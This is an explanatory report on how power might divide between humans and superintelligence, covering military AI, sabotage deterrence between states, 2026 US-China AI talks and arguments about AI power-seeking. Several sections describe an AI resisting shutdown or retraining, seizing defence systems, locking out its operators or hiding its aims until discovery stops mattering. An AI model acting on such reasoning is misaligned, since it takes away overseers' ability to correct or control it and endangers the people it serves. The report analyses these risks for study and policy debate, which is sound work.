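# Uplift, subjugation or partnership: scenarios for the balance of power between humans and superintelligence

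## What does a balance of power between humans and a superintelligence mean?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that far outperforms people at nearly everything they care about being good at. Philosophers, economists, computer scientists and military theorists have written about how power would be divided if one were built. Some of them picture a balance between rival states, each with its own superintelligence, while others picture a balance between humanity and the machine. Their conclusions rest on argument or on models that depend on assumptions, because the only observed cases concern states, animal species and much weaker machines.

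Many of the terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The military theorist Ben Zweibelson brings this wording into war studies in *The Singleton Paradox* (2023). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Both definitions concern thinking, so an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could meet either one without controlling any robots. It would then rely on people for all repairs and chip deliveries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something closer to human level, but Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses AGI and ASI interchangeably, so its forecasts about AGI concern something stronger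 than many other writers mean by the term.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals give weight to what humans want. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns this into a number, α, between 0 and 1:

AI's payoff = (1 − α) × (output toward its own goal) + α × (human payoff)

At α = 0, the AI gives people resources only in exchange for something they provide. At α = 1, its only goals are theirs. "Goal" here is shorthand for what the system reliably does, and implies nothing about an inner life. A value such as 0.9 means little by itself because it depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs. Humans also have conflicting goals, so an AI in perfect agreement with one country's general staff may act against a neighbouring country.

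A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder, whether a state, a firm or a machine, to dominate all rivals. Bostrom meant complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) narrows the idea to having an effective countermeasure against every move an opponent could make, which is still a demanding standard. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Better factories and code alone would not undermine that ability.

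Such a lead could produce a singleton, which Bostrom's earlier note *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone had an interest in obeying. Zweibelson uses the word mostly for an AI that takes over running a society and then civilisation, but under Bostrom's definition a singleton could be entirely human.

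The alternative is a multipolar world, in which nobody has a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom thought a singleton more likely than not in the long run. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) replies that none of the arguments for dominance by a single AI makes that outcome certain. This is true, but it is compatible with Bostrom's estimate.

### From rival states to a machine that people built

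In international relations, states rely on a balance of power because no world government exists to enforce their promises. A state that fears a stronger rival arms itself or joins others against it. The essay *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the result as a long series of arrangements under which "no state gains absolute mastery over others". People also use the phrase "balance of power" more loosely, to mean whatever distribution of power exists, however unequal. The looser sense is a safer starting point for discussing superintelligence, because writers dispute whether any equilibrium between it and humans would exist.

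Some of the reasoning about states also applies to humans and AI. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that they too would lack a third party to enforce their agreements. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) borrows the logic of nuclear deterrence: peace is stable if two parties each know that attacking could bring about their own destruction, but not if one finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty. Judging only from the past, the 2024 essay expects countries to keep a degree of stability as long as the major actors are human, even if they have AI advisers. It expects AIs that acted as independent political and military entities to bring "a new, uncharted disequilibrium".

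Other parts of the concept carry over badly. States have never been able to choose their rivals' goals, whereas the developers of an ASI would at least try to choose its goals. The publisher's summary of Bostrom's book compares humans facing a superintelligence to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, but adds that humans, unlike gorillas, "get to make the first move". An early ASI would also depend on electricity, chips and labour that people provide and could withhold.

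*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* offers a less comforting comparison from ecology. A predator needs its prey, so it has a reason not to hunt it to extinction. An invasive species that lives as the natives do has no such reason for restraint, and developers design AI precisely to do what humans do. The comparison is a fair warning about competition, but it largely leaves out the first move, which humans have and no native species ever had.

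Zweibelson observes that a nuclear bomb does only what its designers made it to do and cannot adopt a new purpose, whereas an ASI might. Analogies with arms control therefore capture the rivalry between ASI owners but leave out the ASI's own part in the balance of power.

### Uplift, subjugation and partnership

For convenience, this report groups the possible outcomes under three headings: uplift, subjugation and partnership. Zweibelson's 2026 essay covers much of the same ground but sorts people by belief into "boomers", who expect AI to remain a controllable tool, "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "groomers", who think AGI is unstoppable but manageable. It also predicts a series of conflicts, first between humans racing to build AGI, then between those who have it and those who do not, and finally between humans and AGI. The conflicts among humans belong under uplift, the last one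 leads to subjugation, and the sequence does not include a lasting partnership. There are also finer classifications, such as the physicist Max Tegmark's list of twelve scenarios.

Under uplift, humans stay in command and ASI escalates their conflicts. This is benign only in that nobody overthrows humanity as a whole, and the losing side could still fare terribly. To convey the scale, Zweibelson imagines Germany invading Poland in the 1930s with stealth bombers and modern fighter jets. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a winner might then stop every other AI programme by force and offer the losers non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about an earlier stage, when destabilising advances raise the odds of war between great powers. All of this assumes that somebody can direct the ASI as they like. *AI Governance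 to Avoid Extinction* (2025) questions that assumption, arguing that advanced AI will probably have goals of its own and that pursuing dominance through AI may therefore be "fundamentally flawed". Human command can also weaken gradually, as when military operators move from making each decision to only supervising it.

Under subjugation, the ASI holds the power to decide, and it rules humans, keeps them, pushes them aside or eliminates them. It could do this without hating anyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a system with a strong goal of preserving itself, which gives it a reason to prevent people from switching it off. The surest way is to end its reliance on them and then remove their ability to interfere, in the extreme case by killing them. Subjugation also includes much gentler arrangements. Bostrom writes that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable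 in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and otherwise leaving people alone. People might live well under it, but if they could neither overrule nor remove it, they would have lost the power to decide. Because the scenarios are grouped by who holds that power, this still counts as subjugation, though the word is harsh for a friendly machine.

Partnership requires that humans and ASI both keep real influence and both gain. Mohseni distinguishes two easily confused standards for measuring gain. The pre-AI baseline is how well off humans were before the AI existed. The disagreement point is what each side ends up with if bargaining fails. For humans, it can be lower than the baseline, because a powerful AI could take land, energy or materials from them in a conflict or simply by competing for them. To use invented figures, if human welfare was 100 before the AI and would fall to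 40 if bargaining failed, an offer of 60 would be worth accepting. That settlement would be peaceful, and both sides would prefer it to the alternative, but it would not be a partnership because it would leave humans worse off than if the AI had never been built.

### The questions that sort a scenario

To place a scenario under one of these headings, it helps to ask who sets the ASI's goals, whether the ASI needs anything from humans, and whether humans can still harm it. These questions follow Mohseni's model, in which humans stay above their pre-AI baseline only if the AI is aligned or they have leverage over it, meaning they can withhold something from it or harm it.

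The parties to a balance of power depend on where the ASI's goals come from. If an ASI has no goals apart from those of the people who run it, the other party in any bargain is whoever controls it, as Mohseni notes. A citizen or a foreign government dealing with the ASI is then dealing with its owners. If the goals are an unintended by-product of training, the ASI itself becomes a party. Mixed cases are possible, since α can take any value between 0 and 1.

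An AI's need for humans can also be measured by its independence, the fraction of its full output that it could still produce without them. This ranges from 0 (complete reliance) to 1 (no reliance). Two developments would raise it to 1: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing without people. Mohseni allows that independence might never reach 1 if new tasks for people keep appearing. As long as an AI still needs humans, that need can protect them even if the AI does not care about them. In a simple example from *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, humans can make it unprofitable to prey on them by threatening to produce only enough for their own subsistence.

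Humans could damage an AI by cutting its power, by sabotage or by war. How much the damage matters depends on its size relative to what the AI can produce. Losing ten units of output would halve the production of an AI that makes twenty, but reduce that of an AI that makes two thousand by only half of one per cent. The same attack or power cut therefore gives humans less leverage as the AI's output grows. Mohseni's paper explicitly assumes that humans will lose both kinds of leverage as AI improves.

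In an uplift scenario, an ASI might run a country's power grid and factories, reliably pursuing targets set by the energy ministry. Human crews would still repair the turbines, and an engineer could still disconnect the ASI. The country would gain an enormous industrial lead, and its neighbours would have a new reason to fear it, because the cabinet could switch the factories to making drones within weeks. The main conflict to watch for would be between governments. The scenario would still be uplift if robots took over the turbine halls, as long as the ministry kept control of the ASI's goals.

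A superintelligence that runs a country's electricity grid could subjugate the country without using force. Its goal might be one that nobody chose, such as a drive to keep output growing that arose by accident in training. Robots maintain the power plants, and factories make the system's replacement chips. No government dares to shut it down, because hospitals, water pumps and army depots all depend on the grid. The superintelligence rules the country by deciding who gets electricity.

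Now consider the case where the ASI still has the unchosen goal but lacks the robots and the chip plant, so it loses most of its output whenever the crews stay at home. In this case, the regions have also kept enough old power stations to get through a shutdown, because a threat to shut the system down is only as strong as the country's ability to endure it. Each side has something the other wants and something to lose. The ASI could get parts and maintenance, the population could get cheap power and a say in how much of it industry takes, and both could gain. This would be a partnership, at least for the time being. An ASI whose goals gave great weight to people's welfare, and which left them a veto, might keep to such terms even if it didn't need the crews. With the unchosen goal, the partnership could end through two procurement decisions, one to replace the last repair crews with robots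 and one to move chip production into the ASI's own factories.

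## What would happen to human conflict if people stayed in command of superintelligence?

Under uplift, war is still a conflict between people. Political and military leaders choose the aims, while an ASI invents the weapons, plans the campaigns and runs much of the fighting. How long people could stay in command would depend a good deal on the pace of the fighting, because they can't control decisions that are carried out before they hear of them.

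### Where people stand in a military decision

Armed forces describe a person's role in an automated decision by their position relative to the "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and checking the result. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) describes several such positions. A person *in* the loop makes the decision, and the machine does nothing important without their approval. Drone operators are in the loop, as are gunners whose weapons aim themselves but wait for someone to fire. A person *on* the loop supervises a machine that acts by itself. For example, a missile-defence battery might shoot down incoming rockets unprompted but wait for an officer's decision when its radar detects something as large as an aircraft.

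Many writers call the next step "out of the loop", but Zweibelson prefers *behind* the loop, where people trail after a machine too fast for them to follow. People *under* the loop are already subjugated, because a superintelligence makes decisions for the whole of civilisation, including decisions about war. Uplift requires people to be in the loop or on it. Being behind the loop is a doubtful case, because people's only remaining control is through the goals they set in advance.

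Several pressures move people further from military decisions, and nearly all come from a shortage of human time. Hypersonic missiles manoeuvre so fast that a person struggles to respond. Swarms contain more machines than an operator can track, and checking a thousand drones at ten seconds each would take nearly three hours. Sensors also collect more data than any staff could read. Zweibelson compares this to Twitter, where users were posting more than 500 million messages a day when he wrote. That was far too many for human reviewers, so software did much of the filtering. Danger to soldiers is another pressure. Remote control solves that problem without handing over the decision, because a drone pilot can sit on another continent, but it doesn't help when the pilot is too slow.

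If an enemy lets its machines fire without human approval, an armed force has less time to seek approval before firing its own. Zweibelson therefore suggests that armed forces might end up reserving only the most catastrophic decisions for people, and might give up even those once an opponent signals that it has handed such decisions to a superior AI.

His own history partly counts against that last step. In 1958 the United States launched SAGE, a computer network for air defence, because jet bombers had become too fast for the older methods. By the time engineers completed it in 1963, Soviet intercontinental missiles had made it obsolete and cut the warning time further. People nevertheless kept the decision to fight a nuclear war. They could do so because some of their weapons, above all those on submarines, would survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate hours later. So speed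 may easily force people to let machines handle the interception of a rocket, but they would have to give up the choice between war and peace only if waiting meant losing the ability to retaliate.

### The two-system war

Zweibelson's 2026 essay *Strong Artificial Intelligence* opens with a short story in which a government hands over that choice. OpenAI announces a system smarter than any human in late 2026, and China follows in 2027, partly by stealing and reverse-engineering American work. Western governments adopt a rule that no such system may harm anyone of any nationality. By 2030 the American system has made great advances against cancer and poverty, and has built defences that neutralise incoming nuclear missiles. It then requests control of all American defence systems, arguing that nothing else can stop a Chinese attack.

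On 27 May 2030 it takes control. Within twelve hours the Chinese system calculates that a threat is nearly certain and strikes. The two systems destroy each other without any visible battle, and within hours almost all advanced technology permanently stops working. The machines leave people alive, but with only seventeenth-century technology, and neither side is sure who won.

Zweibelson doesn't say how likely this scenario is, and parts of it are hard to believe. He assumes that nobody could rebuild, even though engineers, textbooks and machine tools would survive a war between computers. The rule against harming people would also protect them very little. Seventeenth-century farming fed well under a billion people, so most of today's eight billion would probably starve even if no machine harmed them directly.

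The story's trigger is more believable than its ending. One side tries to defend itself by sealing its territory against missiles and putting a faster system in charge. The other side sees this as preparation for an attack it could no longer answer. During the Cold War, such fear could build over years, which left people time to talk. In the story, the escalation takes twelve hours, and no human decides to start the war.

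Zweibelson calls this a "phantasmal" war, one that the people caught up in it cannot perceive or understand. In less total versions he describes, an ASI could launch untraceable cyberattacks, crash financial markets and flood social media with convincing fakes, until people can no longer tell what is real. In a second story, at the end of the essay, Chinese ships approach Taiwan, and almost overnight 80 per cent of Taiwanese people stop wanting to resist reunification. The other 20 per cent appear to avoid certain social media or have little access to computers.

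The Taliban did something similar at human speed before the fall of Kabul in 2021. As Zweibelson recounts in the earlier article, they spent years phoning, texting and visiting members of the Afghan security forces to wear down their will to fight. A machine could hold millions of such conversations at once. The Afghan case is decent evidence that persuasion can severely weaken an army, but it took years and worked on troops whose foreign backers were leaving. It gives little reason to think that a whole population could change its mind overnight.

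### A century of military science in a decade

An ASI under human control would change weapons as well as the pace of decisions. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates the possible scale with submarines. Suppose that by 2030 AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a hundred years of ordinary progress, reaching the point otherwise expected around 2130. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one's first deployment, the science of detection would be fifty years ahead of where planners would have expected it at the end of that submarine's service life. According to the paper, nothing in governments' experience prepares them for "a century of military science occurring every decade".

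Hidden submarines let the United States, Britain, France and Russia promise retaliation after almost any first strike. If an enemy could find them all, a government in a crisis would have a reason to launch before it lost them, and the time people have to decide would shrink again.

The tenfold speed-up is a supposition, with no forecast of when or whether it will happen. Some of the underlying research is already under way, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Scientists are trying to use AI to pick out a hull's magnetic trace from background noise, and to search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive detectors easier to deploy.

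Pruet and colleagues present two opposed views of AI's effect on science as a whole. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists sceptical of grand claims about AI, warn that AI might even slow science down if accurate predictions let researchers hold on to wrong theories for longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but concede that there are very few measurements and no sound way to project them forward. This concession deserves some weight because it comes from a company that sells the technology.

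Even with faster discovery, someone would still have to build a seabed sensor, test it in salt water and train crews to use it, and armed forces are often slow at this. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary interviewed for the paper, compared the problem to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. An ASI with robot factories might shorten those steps too, but the claim would then depend on the factories as much as on the science.

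### Would the leader dominate everyone else?

If one country gets this acceleration and its rivals do not, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* and the scenario *AI 2027* both explore how even a small early lead could be enough. Once a country automates AI research, each AI system helps build a better one, and a few months' lead can turn into an enormous gap in capability. Zweibelson, following Aschenbrenner, thinks a lead of three to six months over China might be too short to help the United States much, whereas one or two years would let it exploit its systems and take more care over them.

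Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a country seeking supremacy through superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a nuclear power can keep its launch controls off any network, out of reach of hackers. An attacker might try using miniature drones to block missile launchers with small explosions, but would be unlikely to block every launcher. If an attack disabled 95 per cent of an arsenal of 600 warheads, for example, 30 would remain, and few governments would accept the loss of 30 cities to gain supremacy. Tracking submarines would help the attacker, but it would still need a way to stop land-based missiles.

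Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which lets a country achieve its aims while losing almost nothing. A country with only a decisive advantage might leave its rivals alone, because it could lose some cities in conquering them or have to divert resources from an economic boom at home.

Much of the remaining dispute is about whether power would grow smoothly with better AI or in jumps. Pruet and colleagues imagine a leading country that can either race ahead or agree to rough parity, and a permanently weaker one that can either attack the leader's AI or wait. If the gains come gradually, the weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting, but if they bring sudden dominance, waiting may be worse for the weaker country than a war.

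Steady improvement in the machines can still produce sudden gains. Suppose a military plan contains a trap that becomes visible only six moves ahead. An opponent who can look only five moves ahead will walk into it every time, but one more move of foresight would be enough to avoid it every time. The side with that extra move could also set traps that the other could not avoid.

So far, AI progress has been fairly steady and many groups are close behind the leaders. This supports the view that a lead would make a country richer and more dangerous without making it supreme. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI research were fully automated, which no country has achieved. Zweibelson's claim that nobody could regain parity after losing the race assumes that progress would be sudden.

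### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that expects to fall behind can also try to disable the leader's AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on this, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a rival were close to building an ASI alone, a great power would fear for its survival, because the rival might use the ASI to dominate everyone or might lose control of it. The threatened power would therefore sabotage the project with cyberattacks, or even physical strikes on data centres and power supplies. Knowing this would discourage governments from trying to build an ASI alone.

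Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates the argument as three claims and gives his own odds for each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though other rivals could be in either position.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops ASI and nobody else has anything comparable (about 70 per cent).
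2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. Delaney collects objections to each claim from researchers at several institutes, together with replies, and adds some of his own.

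China might not see the danger in time. Delaney expects its intelligence services to follow American labs closely, since the labs are unlikely to be secure enough to stop them, and an acceleration lasting months or years would give China time to react. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. A sudden breakthrough could also catch Beijing unprepared. Pruet and colleagues also worry that AI may make important discoveries inside a small data centre that outsiders have almost no way of observing.

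Even if China were frightened, it might hold back from attacking. Its options escalate from hacking data centres to paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating leading researchers and launching missile strikes. The most extreme is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics across the United States. Everything beyond hacking would break current norms, and an attack on American soil could bring fierce retaliation. China might prefer to copy or steal American models and stay close behind, although it has fewer chips to run them on.

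There is also no obvious red line. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but the United States could enlarge its AI training runs so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that vague threats can deter too. Russian pilots do not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, which probably makes them more careful. Sabotage could also start small and escalate to show where the limits lie. This seems right for a race that lasts years, but a saboteur who has only weeks does not have time to escalate gradually.

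Delaney argues that the United States would have reason to back down, because American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. If China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own programme as well. But hawks in Washington might treat any concession as surrender, or dismiss the threats as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. The United States could also move its work to fortified underground sites or spread it over many smaller ones. Delaney answers that computing is still very centralised and that hiding it would take time and money. China could also claim to have planted malicious code in American models, which might make the American armed forces afraid to use them.

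Delaney's 25 per cent is the chance of a delay of at least six months, which is a far weaker result than stopping a solo bid for ASI. But it covers only cases in which China actually attacks, and deterrence is most successful when there is no attack. Delaney notes that an American government expecting sabotage might decide not to race visibly. The odds are one researcher's judgement, and they are mainly useful for showing how three claims that each look likely can make an unlikely conclusion when combined.

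Hendrycks and colleagues also think that governments should strengthen this standoff, because it is the safest feasible path. Delaney reasons that a supporter should therefore want data centres far from cities, so that an attack on them kills fewer people, and imperfect cybersecurity, so that a nervous rival can hack them instead of bombing them. Someone who would rather the United States raced should want the opposite. The choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help with alignment, and whether a future shared with China is better or worse than one the United States dominates. Research into verification is worthwhile on any of these views, because without verification each side will suspect the other of secretly racing to build ASI.

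Zweibelson worries that a country might skip milder measures and launch a nuclear first strike, because a rival's project might be vulnerable only just before it succeeds. In his second story, Russia has fallen far behind and detonates four nuclear weapons in low orbit, claiming it was about to be attacked. Forty per cent of satellites in low and middle orbits fail at once and the rest within two days. Delaney likewise thinks Russia may have more reason than China to turn to sabotage, since it cannot otherwise compete.

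### Who gains, and who stays in command?

Uplift is hard to call benign for most people, who would have no share in commanding an ASI. Zweibelson asks whether a regime that had set out to dominate the world would give up that aim once it had nearly unlimited power. A milder winner might promise to leave the losers alone, but Delaney doubts that American assurances to China could be binding, because the usual international pressure would not work on a country with a decisive advantage.

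One remedy he mentions is to build the promise into the ASI. Its specifications would forbid it to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to build a successor without this safeguard. China might find that reassuring, but the safeguard would also give the ASI a veto over its owners. The winner could therefore make a believable promise only by giving up some of the human command that defines uplift.

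The prospects of countries without an ASI would depend on how much one costs. If it needs far more computing than anyone has yet bought, Pruet and colleagues expect that only the United States and perhaps China could afford it, and that other countries would risk military irrelevance without an international agreement. If it becomes cheap, small groups could develop weapons that destabilise everyone.

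Citizens of the winning country could lose as well. The security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that governments would use AI for constant surveillance, to suppress dissent and to concentrate decisions among fewer people. An ASI that replaces soldiers and officials also removes the people who might refuse an order, so "humans in command" could mean a president and a dozen aides. The experts also worried about "riskless warfare", which would do leaders less political damage because fewer of their own soldiers would die, but would be as dangerous as ever for the people attacked.

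Competition also makes it harder for people in command to stay there. Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill, whom Zweibelson quotes, argue that once one side uses AI to speed up its decisions, the other comes under pressure to do the same. Fear of losing can also lead a government to accept risks it would otherwise reject. After the Russian explosions in Zweibelson's second story, the United States and its NATO allies switch on an AI defence network, and the leaders of 27 nations swear that only humans control its major decisions. A week later, the system locks out its operators around the world.

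This pressure is stronger for some decisions than for others, however. Waiting a minute for human approval could be fatal in missile defence, but a day's delay would hardly matter when choosing which weapons to buy or whether to begin a campaign. Governments could keep people in charge of many such slower decisions with little disadvantage, even if a rival did not. An agreement between rivals could help keep people in charge of some faster decisions, if each side could check that the other was complying.

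### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due in November. President Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the White House's name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about ASI in particular.

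On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what the US wanted from its talks with China. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, but said they would go on competing. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent through data centres abroad.

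Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his earlier argument that regulation would hold back American innovation. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start.

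The Chinese accounts are vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that principle to a much wider range of operations.

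Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that they have yet to settle which operations count as major. The word "involved" is equally vague, since it covers both an officer who approves every strike and a president who signs one order at the start of a campaign and leaves the machines to choose the targets. In Zweibelson's terms, the wording could cover a person in the loop, on the loop or perhaps even well behind the loop.

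The pledge also covers only how the two countries use AI in war. As Bessent described it, it does not limit the race to build more capable systems or rule out sabotage. An incident channel might help prevent a malfunction from being mistaken for an attack, if each side believed what the other said. The dispute over chips continues, and China's foreign and commerce ministries have both objected to the new American rules. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

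## How could a superintelligence come to rule or displace humans?

Under subjugation, an ASI has the final say over what happens to people. It might take that power against their wishes, through deceit, threats or force. People might also hand over power gradually, because machines do each job better and more cheaply, until nothing important depends on a human. A takeover requires an AI that seeks power, but gradual displacement could happen simply because people and organisations keep competing with each other.

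### Why very different goals could lead to a power grab

People who fear an AI takeover worry that power would help an AI with almost any purpose, though few of them expect anyone to build one whose purpose is to rule. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) works through this argument in detail. For example, an AI that routes cargo ships and an AI that looks for new drugs would both do better with more computers and more money, and neither would achieve anything after somebody switched it off.

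Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, because the same intermediate steps are useful for many final goals. Following Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, Carlsmith lists five such steps: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Keeping one's goals is the least obvious. If engineers retrained the drug-hunting AI to write advertisements, it would find no more drugs, so its present goal gives it a reason to resist.

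*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a 2021 model in which Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to express this mathematically. The model defines power as the ability to reach valuable states later, and under most possible goals it is better to keep options open. Suppose, for example, that shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on leaves ten others within reach. If each of the eleven is equally likely to be the one a goal ranks highest, staying on is better under about 91 per cent of goals. But developers shape an AI's goals through training, which may make goals compatible with shutdown much more common than in this example.

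Some experimental evidence comes from simple systems. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for spotting them. Both teams still learned to grab the objects, move them and lock them in place. Carlsmith concedes that it is unclear to what extent these AIs were planning. The experiment shows that training can teach a system to take control of useful objects, which is very different from taking control of people.

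A faulty goal does not always lead to a power grab. Carlsmith imagines an AI that is meant to supply electricity to two towns but, in certain storms, supplies only one. That could be very harmful, but the harm would be limited to the town that lost electricity. It would be a different kind of problem if the AI hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or prevented engineers from removing it from the grid.

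### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith breaks the worry into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. An ASI with its own goals would easily fit this description, but a much weaker system might fit it too.

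In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Carlsmith (2023) compares their answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
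| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
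| All six, multiplied | about 5% | about 0.2% |

An existential catastrophe, roughly, is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. It need not kill anyone.

Carlsmith has doubts about the second premise because collections of narrow tools might do most of the work without any system that plans. On the third, he thinks it would be very hard to make an AI that never sought power under any circumstances, because today's methods select systems for how well they behave on tests and don't give developers direct control over the systems' objectives. It might be much easier to make one that behaves well in the situations it meets. Testing should expose many problems, and training hard against visible power-seeking may remove much of it.

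The fourth premise requires people to have ignored or mishandled earlier, smaller accidents. Carlsmith thinks this is fairly likely because some developers will be much less careful than others and will pressure the rest to keep up. A trillion-dollar disaster would cost about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, but it would still be far less severe than the loss of all human power in the fifth premise.

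Multiplying his figures gives a 14 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster and a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He calls the numbers unstable and warns that they could be too low or too high. A long chain of premises tends to lower the total, since people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, and this one leaves out catastrophes that could happen without all six premises being true. The estimate could be too high because most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, which may have coloured his judgement.

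The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether people would build dangerous systems, but far more optimistic about what would happen after that. When asked directly for the overall probability, they said 1 per cent, about five times the product of their answers to the separate questions, which suggests that the exact figures are not very reliable. They also gave a 6 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070.

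Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, and he notes that superforecasters have a less proven record on questions about the distant future. He also regards the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill matters less. This last point is fair but explains little of the gap, because without the sixth premise his figures still give about a 5 per cent chance that humanity loses power, and theirs about half of one per cent.

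The biggest disagreement is over the fifth premise, which depends on whether people would recover control after a disaster. Carlsmith himself gives reasons to think they might. Accidents at nuclear power stations led countries such as the United States to build fewer of them, and a frightening AI incident could likewise bring recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on certain systems. But such corrections take time, and there would be less time if AI were speeding up AI research. Safer methods might also cost more, leaving careful developers behind careless ones. An AI with long-term goals could behave well for years after its release, until being discovered was no longer much of a threat to it.

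### Would an AI seek that much power?

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone seeks power over the whole world, and most people would not want it. Anyone predicting a takeover therefore has to show that an AI would care so little about humanity that it would let humanity permanently lose power in order to get what it wanted.

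For misalignment to lead an AI to disempower humans, the AI's goals would have to be wrong in a way that made that outcome acceptable. The AI might give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value something else so much that a large enough gain would outweigh the loss. Showing that AI will probably be misaligned is not enough, because, as Thorstad says, an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned too.

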